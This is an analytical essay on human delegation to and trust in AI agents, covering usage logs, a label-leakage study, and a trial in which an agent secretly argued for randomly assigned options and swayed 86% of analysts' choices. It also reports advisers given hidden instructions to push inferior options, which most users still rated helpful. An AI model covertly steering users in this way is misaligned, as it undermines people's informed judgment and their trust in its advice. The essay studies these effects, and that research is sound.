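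People may also turn off the prompts because they are tired of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts, but the decline is what we would expect from approval fatigue.

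People may push back less often as they gain experience, even though they interrupt more. If a user rejects 3% of permission prompts and a turn has five, the chance of at least one rejection in that turn is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. If Anthropic doesn't count rejections as interruptions, a beginner who interrupts 5% of turns could be objecting more often than an experienced user who interrupts 9%.

Some users may move from checking each step to watching for trouble, but these averages can't show that they do, because the people who approve automatically may not be the people who interrupt. Comparing interruption rates in sessions with and without manual approval would be a useful first check. Randomly turning approval prompts on or off for new users would be a better test.

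Automatic approval has since become harder to interpret. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Users may now work without manual approval only because they never changed the settings, so newer figures aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

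### Two programmers with the same approval rate

Suppose two programmers maintain the library's online catalog. Each runs 50 Claude Code sessions a month, approves everything automatically in 20 of them (40%), and interrupts 9% of turns. One reads the finished changes line by line in a separate editor before publishing them, while the other publishes once the page loads.

If the flaw and detection rates are the same as in the librarian's paragraph, six of the 20 automatic sessions leave a flaw. The careful programmer catches 90% of flaws and publishes an average of 0.6 a month, while her colleague catches 20% and publishes 4.8. Their Claude Code logs can look identical if the careful programmer fixes by hand the flaws she catches.

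If the careful programmer sends the flaws back to the agent, the log contains more correction requests, and she may look less satisfied than her colleague even though her catalog works better. Automatic approval shows that both programmers rely on the agent to act unattended, but not whether they rely on its finished work, and it is even weaker evidence of trust. The careful programmer may think highly of the agent and still read every line because she is responsible for the catalog.

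### Classifying what people ask for

For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic used its language model Claude to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each meaningful decision to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

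Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions, 140% more than the five for a novice's. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the model and other factors, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions, or only 41% more over four steps. The rating depended partly on how precise people's directions were, and a precise request may give the agent more to do regardless of the user's expertise.

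Anthropic sorts the ways people work with Claude in ordinary conversations into five types, which it groups as automation or augmentation. *Automation* covers directive conversations, in which the user hands over a task ("translate this document"), and feedback loops, in which the user asks for changes to the result ("make it more casual"). *Augmentation* covers working through a task together, getting feedback on one's own work, and learning.

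These categories don't match delegation and steering exactly. A conversation where someone accepts the first draft of an email and one where someone asks for five revisions can both count as automation. The transcripts also can't show whether either person rewrites the email after copying it into another program.

The trade publication PPC Land reports that augmentation made up 52% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026. The mix of uses changed much more. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell seven percentage points to 12% of conversations, while personal use rose seven points to 42%. The one-point rise in augmentation could easily reflect changes in who was using Claude and for what.

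The same edition reports that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work through a task with Claude and less likely to hand it over with a directive request. The automatic approvals in Claude Code suggest roughly the opposite about experience. Anthropic warns that it can't observe people who signed up a year earlier and have since left. The two comparisons also cover different products and measure experience in different units, one in months and the other in sessions.

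The product people use seems to strongly influence how they divide work with AI. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of the Economic Index, had a model rate from 1 to 5 how much people left to Claude's judgment. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks.

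For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both used Sonnet models. But people chose which product to open, so some may have picked Claude Code because they wanted a finished post without much discussion.

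The June edition also offers more direct evidence about trust by linking usage to a survey of about 9,700 people. People with a larger share of automated sessions said AI could do more of their work on its own. Anthropic notes that either could cause the other. People may hand over whole tasks because they already think AI is capable, or they may come to think so after seeing what it can do.

### The same request to a search product and an agent

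To compare an agent with a chatbot, researchers need cases where people give both the same work. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) looks for such cases in the logs of Perplexity, which sells an AI search product called Search. In February 2026, Perplexity released Computer, an agent that can also run code, create files and operate other services.

The researchers sampled 100,000 people who had used both products between February 27 and May 27. They looked for pairs of sessions that the same person had opened with almost exactly the same words, and kept only pairs in which Computer had used at least one tool for carrying out work, such as running code or creating a file. From these matches, they drew 10,000 pairs by 8,357 people.

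| | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine working time per session, average | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Machine working time per session, median | 14 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Sessions in which the product paused for the user | 0.8% | 38% |
| Sessions in which the user stopped the product | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Follow-up messages asking for verification | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Follow-up messages asking for an addition | 12.5% | 14.2% |

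Because the comparison includes only sessions in which Computer used such a tool, it covers real delegated work but leaves out sessions in which the agent only answered a question. The 26-minute figure therefore applies to sessions in which the agent does substantial work, and an average request to Computer may take less time. The pairs may also be unusual, since someone who sends the same words to both products may be testing them, or may have tried one after being disappointed by the other.

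People seldom stop Computer before it finishes, which shows that they rely on it. The researchers infer from the similar stop rates that people also largely trust it to finish, but the rates may have other causes. A user who goes to lunch during a 26-minute job isn't there to stop it if it goes wrong. Computer also paused for approval in 24% of sessions, which let people object without pressing stop.

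The follow-up messages changed less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes a shift toward "higher-order work such as verification and extension," based on 15,507 follow-ups in 1,000 pairs of sessions. The increase in requests for additions is probably real, but the 0.8-point increase in verification could be due to chance, even if we treat every message as independent. People may also have checked Computer's work without typing anything.

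The paper's largest claim is that Computer cut the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36. Nobody timed people doing these tasks. The 36 minutes are the agent's 26 plus an assumed 10 for writing the request and reviewing the result. The 269 minutes come mostly from counting each terminal command the agent ran as 5 minutes of human work and each new file as 15. By this method, 12 unnecessary commands would add an hour to the estimated human time.

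A language model given only the requests produced a similar estimate of 227 minutes, and the researchers report that Computer would still save time even if their times for human actions were seven times too high. But the saving depends heavily on how long review takes. Professionals in OpenAI's GDPval test spent an average of 109 minutes reviewing a model's attempt. Using that figure instead of the assumed 10 minutes raises the total to 135 minutes and cuts the saving from 87% to 50%. The assumed 10 minutes could easily be too low, though 109 could be too high here if the GDPval tasks were longer.

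The researchers also report that, among 8,000 users, 59% of Computer requests fell outside the person's main occupation, compared with 50% of Search requests. But they inferred that occupation from the topic each person searched for most, which makes Search requests more likely to match it. Employment records would provide a fairer test, because someone who works in marketing but mostly searches for health information would appear to be working outside her field whenever she asked Computer for marketing copy.

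### Outside access to company logs

Jerry Ma of Perplexity and Jeremy Yang of Harvard Business School are the study's corresponding authors. PPC Land calls the matching design sound but says it can't remove the authors' interest in the outcome. In a summary of *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang warns that the users were early adopters and that the data cover only one company's products. He also advises reading the time and cost savings as rough orders of magnitude.

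Anthropic has a similar interest in showing that people can safely give its agents more freedom. Other researchers can check the reasoning and arithmetic in such reports, but they usually can't recount the sessions or try a different definition of an interruption. Privacy is a good reason to keep the conversations closed, but closing them also lets the company choose most of the questions that get studied.

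Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups could publish unwelcome findings, but they saw only categories and percentages. A Stanford team found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim.

The outside groups wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, and small differences in wording could produce misleading categories. They first tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations they could read. Some questions that worked there failed on Anthropic's data, and the groups couldn't read those conversations to find out why.

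## A data-science task done by experts and novices with the same agent

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, published a study of whether an agent's work was right and whether the person using it understood that work, which product logs rarely show. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same data-science task, the same agent and 30 minutes. The group included five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. The participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers recorded their screens and prompts.

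The task came from a hiring assessment used at a major US company. In it, a product manager wants a prototype of a model that predicts which employees will leave, to help decide whether the feature is worth building. Participants had to produce a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text, in which they recommended an algorithm, ran the model from start to finish, showed example predictions and discussed what real use would require. The agent was GitHub Copilot running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and participants could use it however they liked.

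The data showed how employees spent their time but not who had left. The brief mentioned this gap and told participants to engineer or simulate the missing column.

### Label leakage

A model's *label* is the outcome it learns to predict. Without a real label, an agent can make one up from the columns it has. vivainsights' *pq_data* (2025), the documentation for one version of the dataset, lists columns such as meeting hours and after-hours collaboration. Suppose the agent assumes that overworked people quit, so it marks employees as leaving if each week they work more than 10 hours outside normal hours and spend more than 20 hours in meetings. It then trains a model on the same two columns.

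| Employee | After-hours work (hours) | Meetings (hours) | Made-up label | Model's prediction | What really happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 22 | Leaves | Leaves | Stays |
| B | 12 | 25 | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| C | 3 | 8 | Stays | Stays | Leaves |
| D | 5 | 24 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| E | 11 | 9 | Stays | Stays | Leaves |
| F | 2 | 15 | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The model matches the made-up label for all six employees, so the notebook shows 100% accuracy. But the model only reproduces the agent's rule. It correctly predicts what really happens to three of the six employees, which is no better than tossing a coin. Nobody could tell this from the dataset, because it doesn't contain the last column. Testing the model on new employees wouldn't help either, because the same rule would label them.

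This error is *label leakage*, in which the columns a model predicts from already contain the answer. The mistake was to present the resulting accuracy as a sign that the model could predict real departures. Making up a label was acceptable, since the brief asked for one, and several rules would have been defensible. Participants could get full marks by keeping the rule's columns out of the model, by pointing out the problem, or by using earlier weeks to predict a later one.

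Of the 20 notebooks, 15 contained a trained model, and 11 of those had label leakage. None of the 11 people responsible noticed it, including four experts. Trained scientists make similar errors. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists 648 papers in 30 fields affected by some form of data leakage, a broader category that also includes testing a model on data it was trained on.

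### Measuring expertise, delegation and results

Ma and colleagues measured expertise with 28 survey questions about seven skills, such as statistics and working with messy data. They called the eight people with the highest scores experts and the other 12 novices, regardless of job title. Seven of the questions asked how often people used AI for each skill, so the score partly reflects experience with AI.

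To measure delegation, two researchers rated each session from H1, where the agent works alone, to H5, where the person is involved throughout. They chose the same level for only half of the sessions, but never differed by more than one level, and settled differences by discussion. Unlike the delegation share in the advertisement experiment, this scale measures who made the decisions, so someone who types little but chooses every step would get a high rating.

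The researchers graded each notebook on *completeness* and *validity*. Completeness covered the four things the brief asked for. Validity covered whether the notebook explained what the missing label meant for the results, created a plausible substitute label, avoided leakage and tested the model properly. They also measured *understanding* by asking people five questions about their own work, such as which columns their model used.

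### Finishing more and understanding less

People who delegated more produced more complete notebooks (a correlation of 0.59) but understood them less (−0.73). The table shows how people worked at each stage and the average grades of their notebooks.

| Stage | Approach | People | Experts | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Pasted in the brief | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Planning | Asked questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
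| Planning | Explored the data and broke the task down | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |
| Building | Left it to the agent | 13 | 3 | 68% | 52% |
| Building | Steered the agent's method | 6 | 5 | 27% | 62% |
| Review | Looked over the surface | 9 | 3 | 79% | 52% |
| Review | Asked questions | 6 | 1 | 46% | 53% |
| Review | Gave critical guidance | 4 | 4 | 16% | 62% |

One participant refused to build anything and doesn't appear in the last two stages. The same four experts explored the data, steered the agent and gave critical guidance, so the three rows with the highest validity mostly describe the same people.

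People who took time to examine the problem completed less of the task. Half of the novices produced a fully working model with example outputs, compared with two of the eight experts. The seven people who best understood their work averaged 30% for completeness, while the other 11 in that comparison averaged 76%. The time limit explains some of this, because someone who spends ten minutes looking at the data has only 20 left to build anything.

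The abstract also says that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work, but the evidence for this is much weaker. People who steered the agent scored 10 percentage points higher for validity than those who let it do the building, a difference of less than one point out of eight. Experts averaged 59% and novices 50%. Among people who trained a model, four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices had leakage, so one more expert with leakage would have made the experts' rate higher than the novices'.

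The grading also favors people who stop early. A notebook without a trained model can't have leakage, so the researchers graded it only on how it handled the missing label. Suppose two people each earn three of the four points available for that. One stops there and gets 75%. The other trains a model, earns neither of the two points for leakage and one of the two for testing, and gets four out of eight, or 50%. Two of the eight experts never trained a model. If both match this example, stopping early raised the experts' average by about six points, which is two-thirds of their lead over the novices.

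The understanding scores have a similar problem. Questions about stages that a person never reached didn't count, and a few lines of code are easier to explain than a finished model. The people who delegated less may really have understood more, but some of them were also scored on less work.

### A data scientist and a designer

One of the experts, a data scientist, began by exploring the data and breaking the task into steps. He wanted to "just go with the most straightforward signal" because simple choices helped him keep track of the work. He steered the agent's method and questioned its output. He answered all the understanding questions correctly and was one of only two participants who recognized the leakage problem. However, his notebook scored one out of eight points for completeness.

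He thought building the whole thing with AI would have made it harder to go back and find what needed attention. "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it," he said. With more time, he would have built a mental map of the data to help him come up with ideas.

One of the novices, a senior designer, sent the agent two prompts. In the first, he pasted in the whole brief and asked for a plan. In the second, he pasted in the list of required outputs and asked whether the prototype included them all. His notebook got full marks for completeness, but he couldn't explain how the model worked. He hadn't realized that the dataset lacked a label, even though this was in the brief he had pasted in. He did say that completing the task well was "a different question entirely" from finishing it.

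The inequality makes his choice look reasonable. He probably couldn't have built the model by hand in half an hour, so T, the time to do the work himself, was very large. He had almost no chance of catching leakage, so checking for longer would mostly have added to c. But the inequality leaves out the option of not building a model at all. The product manager might be better off with no model than with one that only appears to predict who will leave, and the designer had no way to tell whether his model worked.

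Experts did not always work carefully. A senior data scientist split the task among three subagents and ran out of time before he could review the result. He said he doesn't "verify thousands of lines of code" and that this was how he usually worked. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, although the experts averaged 51% and the novices 22%.

Careful work wasn't enough for novices either. Another designer spent the session asking the agent about concepts, built almost nothing, and couldn't recall the details afterward. Expertise seems to let people check the work well, but they still have to decide to do it and leave time for it.

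### Why people missed the errors

The participants also reviewed another analysis, about which employees use Copilot, without AI help. The researchers had planted eight errors in a written plan and a finished notebook. Fourteen of the 20 participants noticed that the analysis excluded employees who didn't use Copilot, whom it needed for comparison. Nobody noticed that the text described a cleaning step the code never carried out, or that the write-up omitted that the notebook's correlations, at about −0.005, showed practically no relationship.

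People were much better at spotting errors they could see by reading the text than errors they could find only by comparing the text with the code or results. Ma and colleagues caution that this exercise may not show how people would review their own work. Still, it suggests that people would miss many errors even if they delegated less. Reading closely did not help one designer much during the main task. She said she could not "really pick out issues" but would keep reading, and her notebook scored 38% for validity.

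Two novices relied on agents to check the work. One had agents critique each other, and the other, the designer, asked whether the prototype met the requirements. Both notebooks were complete but had leakage. The language model that helped grade the notebooks also missed leakage in some of them. The human graders corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on the leakage item.

A model may do better when someone asks about leakage directly. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models a published paper on gesture recognition and asked whether its results were free from data leakage. All six, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, concluded that the system had probably been tested on people whose data was also used to train it. The test used only this one paper, with no sound paper for comparison, so we can't tell how often the models would raise a false alarm.

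If that result holds more widely, one obstacle for novices is not knowing which question to ask. Before reporting any accuracy, an agent could check for them whether the label can be calculated from the columns the model uses. The designer with two prompts might benefit more from this than from extra time to read the code.

Experts also need something to compare the agent's work with. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) describes ten biologists who used an agent to analyze their own images of tissue. All ten checked its work by inspecting images and drawing on what they knew about the tissue. Four opened their data or results in a separate image viewer. One of them got a working view only 24 minutes after the first attempt failed, so checking can take a long time even for people who know what they want to see.

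The biologists could compare the agent's cell boundaries with the original image. Ma and colleagues' participants had no record of real departures to compare with the model's predictions, so they had to notice that the label and the predictions came from the same columns, or suspect that the accuracy was implausibly high.

### Reported trust and observed delegation

Before the session, people answered four questions about trust in AI. Two were about how much they trusted it with data analysis and how comfortable they were delegating that work. The other two were about how much they trusted AI agents to work without human oversight and how comfortable they were delegating high-stakes professional tasks. Their answers correlated with how they felt after the session.

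| Reported after the session | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the output | +0.68 |
| Engagement | +0.62 |
| Satisfaction with how they used AI | +0.53 |
| Feeling successful | +0.45 |
| Mental load | −0.39 (not significant) |

People who trusted AI more were more confident in their notebooks, but trust did not correlate significantly with the notebooks' completeness or validity. The observed level of delegation was related to completeness and understanding but not significantly to any of the feelings in the table.

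The link between trust and confidence has other possible explanations. Someone who tends to give high ratings will score high on both. People with more expertise also reported more trust (a correlation of 0.51), so some of the confidence may come from knowing the subject. The link between trust and validity wasn't significant, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one, because with 17 notebooks graded for validity, a correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

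Ma and colleagues also compared the level of involvement people reported beforehand with the level they observed. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and the other five matched. The average gap was about one level for novices and close to zero for experts, and the researchers describe experts as calibrated or inclined to underestimate their involvement. But none of the eight experts matched. Three overstated their involvement and five understated it, so their errors cancelled out in the average.

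The wording of the question probably explains some of the mismatch. The question was about the role AI agents can play in a person's typical work, and the designer with two prompts chose the option that an agent "requires human input to successfully complete the task." That could accurately describe design work, but we can't infer from it how much he would leave to an agent on a data-science task he couldn't do himself.

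Two of the four trust questions asked about data analysis, but the people who delegated more in this small group still reported less trust on average. Ma and colleagues report trust on a scale where zero is the group average. The 13 people who let the agent do the building averaged −0.21, while the six who steered it averaged +0.68. The experts are one likely reason, since they generally trusted AI more but also knew enough to steer it.

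*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes the classic view that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. This could explain why people with little trust in the agent still delegate, since they may trust their own ability even less. A rough test is to subtract each person's expertise score from their trust score. The average difference is 0.03 for those who left the building to the agent and 0.15 for those who steered it, so the rule doesn't separate the two groups here. A fairer test would ask people how confident they were about this particular task.

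The designer who trusted AI least still let the agent do the building. She reported high mental load and little confidence in the result, even though her notebook was 63% complete. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it," she said. "But I need to." Her log would show heavy reliance on the agent, but she relied on it because she didn't know how to do the task herself.

### The time limit, the task and the missing comparison

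All 20 people worked at the same company, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Only one of the eight experts had low trust, so the effects of trust and expertise are nearly impossible to separate. Thinking aloud may also have slowed people down or made them reflect more than usual.

The 30-minute limit probably hid some of the value of expertise. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed 36 graduate students who used AI for data analysis. Technical experience predicted success on homework with plenty of time, but the advantage may have disappeared in exercises of about 15 minutes per task. The experts in the newer study might also have finished more and caught more errors given a day. The students' homework results suggest that novices would have gained less from the extra time.

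The researchers chose a task with a gap that the agent tended to fill badly. The task is useful for studying whether people notice an error, but it can't show how often agents make such errors in ordinary work. According to GitHub (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 became unavailable in most of Copilot on September 1, 2026, more than a month before the paper appeared. A newer model might warn users about leakage without being asked, which might help novices more than experts because novices are less likely to recognize the problem themselves.

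Participants also chose how much to delegate, so it is unclear whether the designer understood little because he delegated so much, or the reverse. Randomly assigning some people to hand over the whole task and others to work through it in steps would help separate these explanations, especially if both groups included experts and novices.

An earlier experiment addressed a different question but provides firmer evidence about cause, because it randomly assigned access to AI. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested nontechnical consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2024. Some had GPT-4 and training in using it, while others had training in using ordinary web resources. The 487 people in the main analysis worked on data-science problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve by itself.

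Access to GPT-4 raised scores by 49 percentage points for coding, 20 for statistics and 18 for building a predictive model. On the predictive model, the closest of the three to the employee task, the consultants with GPT-4 still did much worse than data scientists working without AI. They also became worse than the other group at judging which problems GPT-4 could solve, even though they had just spent hours using it.

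## Analysts whose agent had a randomly assigned preference

Graders could mark label leakage wrong in the notebooks that Ma and colleagues collected because it is an error. Many of an analyst's choices have more than one defensible answer, but an agent can still lean toward one. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used coin flips to set which way the agent leaned, then recorded what 50 analysts chose.

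The analysts practiced causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what a program or treatment changed. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. All of them passed a test of causal inference, and 65% had a graduate degree or at least six years' experience, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Its headline overstates their expertise by calling them top experts. Just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports in German.

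Their client was a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to extend the service to everyone if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and to stop it otherwise. The board did not say what it meant by productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's diagram of the five decisions.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
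|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how much each group of farms changed over time | Compare the groups' results directly and adjust for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | Those that enrolled | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each farm produces |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Discontinue it |

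For each analyst and each decision, a separate coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue for that option. It had to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

### Yield per hectare or yield per dollar

Suppose a farm spends $1,000 per hectare to grow 5,000 kilograms of wheat. After joining the service, it uses more fertilizer and spends $1,040 per hectare to grow 5,250 kilograms. Other farms stay the same. The farm's yield per hectare has risen by 5%, which is enough to meet the board's threshold, but its yield per dollar has risen by only 1%, from 5.00 kilograms to 5.05, which is not enough.

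Both measures are sensible. A cooperative short of land might prefer the one based on hectares, and a cooperative short of cash might prefer the one based on costs. An agent leaning toward hectares could truthfully point out that fertilizer prices don't distort that measure, while one leaning toward costs could truthfully point out that a bigger harvest is no gain if it costs as much as it earns. An analyst who hears only one of these arguments may well make a different recommendation to the board than an analyst who hears the other.

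新智元 reports that, in the trial's data, each of the four analytical choices could move the estimate by several percentage points. That is enough to change the answer, because the threshold is 3% to 4%.

### What the coin flips changed

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent preferred 86% of the time. Because the agent's preference was randomly assigned, they would have matched it about half the time if the agent had no influence.

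Herdagdelen and colleagues report the same result as an effect of 72 percentage points. About 86 analysts in 100 would choose hectares with an agent leaning toward hectares, compared with about 14 with an agent leaning toward costs. If nobody deliberately chose the opposite of the agent's preference, the random assignment determined about 72 decisions in 100. The other 28 would have been the same with either agent, and half of those matched the agent's preference by chance.

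| Effect of the agent's lean on | Percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option people chose (four analytical decisions) | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Dropping a side they had already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending something at odds with their own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |

The second row covers analysts who already had a view. When the agent disagreed, 60% of them switched. The 53-point difference implies that about 7% switched when it agreed. These figures probably come from few decisions, because 77% of the time the agent gave its preference before the analyst had formed a view. That leaves about 46 of the 200 analytical decisions, and the agent would have disagreed on roughly half of them.

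The agent may have had no direct effect on the recommendation or a large one, since a p-value of 0.069 implies a range of roughly −1 to 35 points. It could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the analyst's estimate. By the time an analyst reached the recommendation, she already had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold. If her estimate was 1%, arguing for extending the service meant going against the board's rule.

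An exploratory analysis fits this explanation. Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the agent's leans on the four analytical decisions to predict whether each analyst would recommend extending or discontinuing, and were right 82% of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% figure is less reliable than the 86% because a prediction rule can look more accurate than it is with so few analysts. They also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. That might matter for a borderline result like the effect of 17 points, but it could hardly produce an effect of 72 points.

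### Who made the decision

On most of the analytical decisions in the trial, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about determined which option they picked, even though they kept the formal right to pick either one at any point. Afterward, they recalled most of their decisions accurately.

The agent influenced the analysts without deceiving anyone. According to KIberblick, the researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option." It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other, and on 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

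This is a problem for any measure of control that counts who made each decision. If an analyst reads the agent's case for hectares and then types "use yield per hectare," the decision could easily count as hers in a tally like Anthropic's for Claude Code sessions. The delegation share in the advertisement experiment wouldn't capture the agent's influence either, since a preference takes up almost no text. Herdagdelen and colleagues could detect that influence only because they had assigned the agent's preference at random and could compare the two groups.

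A reviewer looking for errors wouldn't notice the agent's influence either, because yield per hectare is a perfectly good measure.

When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

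The 15% doesn't show that the analysts were manipulated without knowing it, as some news coverage said. People asked to justify a method usually give reasons for it and rarely say where they first heard them. An analyst who learned about weighting from a textbook wouldn't mention the textbook. And 52% is barely a majority, so many analysts evidently didn't feel that the recommendation was mainly theirs. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people "were persuaded or went along."

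Still, people can be wrong about what influenced them, and experience doesn't necessarily help. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. The prices influenced estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

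According to IT之家's report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect in Anthropic's trial. Fifty people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. But if people with low trust deferred about as often as people with high trust, deferring is no better a sign of trust than accepting a draft or leaving an agent to work alone.

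### Whether it was reasonable to go along

The analysts had good reasons to defer to the agent. They knew the method but not farming, and they had about an hour. If two options are equally defensible, spending half an hour choosing between them may be a waste of time. Researchers usually define overreliance as accepting a wrong recommendation, and neither recommendation was wrong here.

Working with the agent may also have made the analyses better. IT之家 reports that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time was 65 minutes instead of 90. These figures are weak evidence that AI caused the difference, because only 11 people worked without it (so 55% is six of them) and 新智元 reports that they had chosen to do so. But an analyst who found the agent's code reliable had some reason to listen to its advice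 on method.

The argument for deferring to the agent is weaker from the board's point of view. Even if two measures are equally defensible in general, one may suit this cooperative better, and the agent's randomly assigned preference gave no information about which one. If the members are struggling to pay for fertilizer, yield per dollar is the better measure, and a good analyst would ask about that or at least raise it.

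It was also in the board's interest to know how fragile the result was. If the estimate is 5% under one reasonable measure and 1% under another, the most useful thing an analyst can report is that the answer depends on the measure. An analyst who goes along with the agent every time gets a single number and can defend each step that led to it. KIberblick reports that people who followed the agent's preference every time were no less sure of their recommendation than the others.

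Cases in which analysts changed their minds are harder to judge. Changing one's mind in response to a better argument is reasonable, and the agent's arguments were honest. But these analysts heard a good case for one side and often nothing for the other, so they could have been persuaded by true statements without being well informed.

All of this assumes an honest agent, and people may not notice when they have a dishonest one. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. In the financial scenarios, they raised the preference for inferior options by up to 38 percentage points, yet 87% of people called one type of misaligned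 adviser helpful and 79% called the other type helpful. An analyst who defers to an agent because it seems sensible would probably defer to a dishonest one too.

### One model behind many analyses

The trial looks less worrying than ordinary use because the agents' preferences were assigned at random. Half of the agents argued for each option, so they pushed analysts toward different options. Outside the trial, people using the same model would probably get agents with the same preference and be pushed toward the same option.

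Anthropic's agent has preferences of its own. When the researchers assigned it no preference, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports.

Suppose 40 consultancies evaluate the advisory service separately. If they split evenly between two options on each of the four analytical choices, any given combination would appear in about one report in 16, or two or three of the 40. If they instead all used the same model, with the same preferences, and followed each preference 86% of the time, about 55% (0.86⁴) would make all four choices the agent's way, so about 22 reports would use the same analysis. A reader could take this agreement as strong evidence about the service, even though much of it would reflect one model's preferences. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus.

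That estimate may be too high, because the agents in the trial had instructions to argue for a side, and an agent with a default preference may mention it less forcefully. At a follow rate of 70%, about 24% of the reports would match on all four choices, which is still about four times the share under an even split.

Human analysts might not split evenly either, since people trained from the same textbooks share habits. Still, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues note that researchers testing the same hypothesis on the same data often choose different methods and reach different conclusions. Some uniformity would be welcome because it makes studies easier to compare. But people may never discuss an agent's default, whereas a profession argues about its conventions in public and can change them.

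A model's leanings may also depend on the subject. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers measured agents' beliefs, then had the agents analyze identical numbers presented as evidence on different questions. In all three domains, agents reached an affirmative conclusion most often when it fit their beliefs and least often when it contradicted them. If 40 consultancies used such a model, their errors could all be in the same direction, much as the advertisements made with one agent resembled each other.

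Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents could present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving their own. KIberblick advises people to write down which option they lean toward before they prompt the agent. The trial didn't test any of these.

### Checking answers that can be wrong

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the first remedy in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using questions with a known right answer. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a chatbot was being deceptive. Sampura Research led the study, with coauthors from Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

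Some people answered alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence in them to discourage people from just taking its top answer. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

With this help, overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7%. The groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, but a rise on the questions Sonnet got right mostly offset this. The table shows the results per 1,000 questions.

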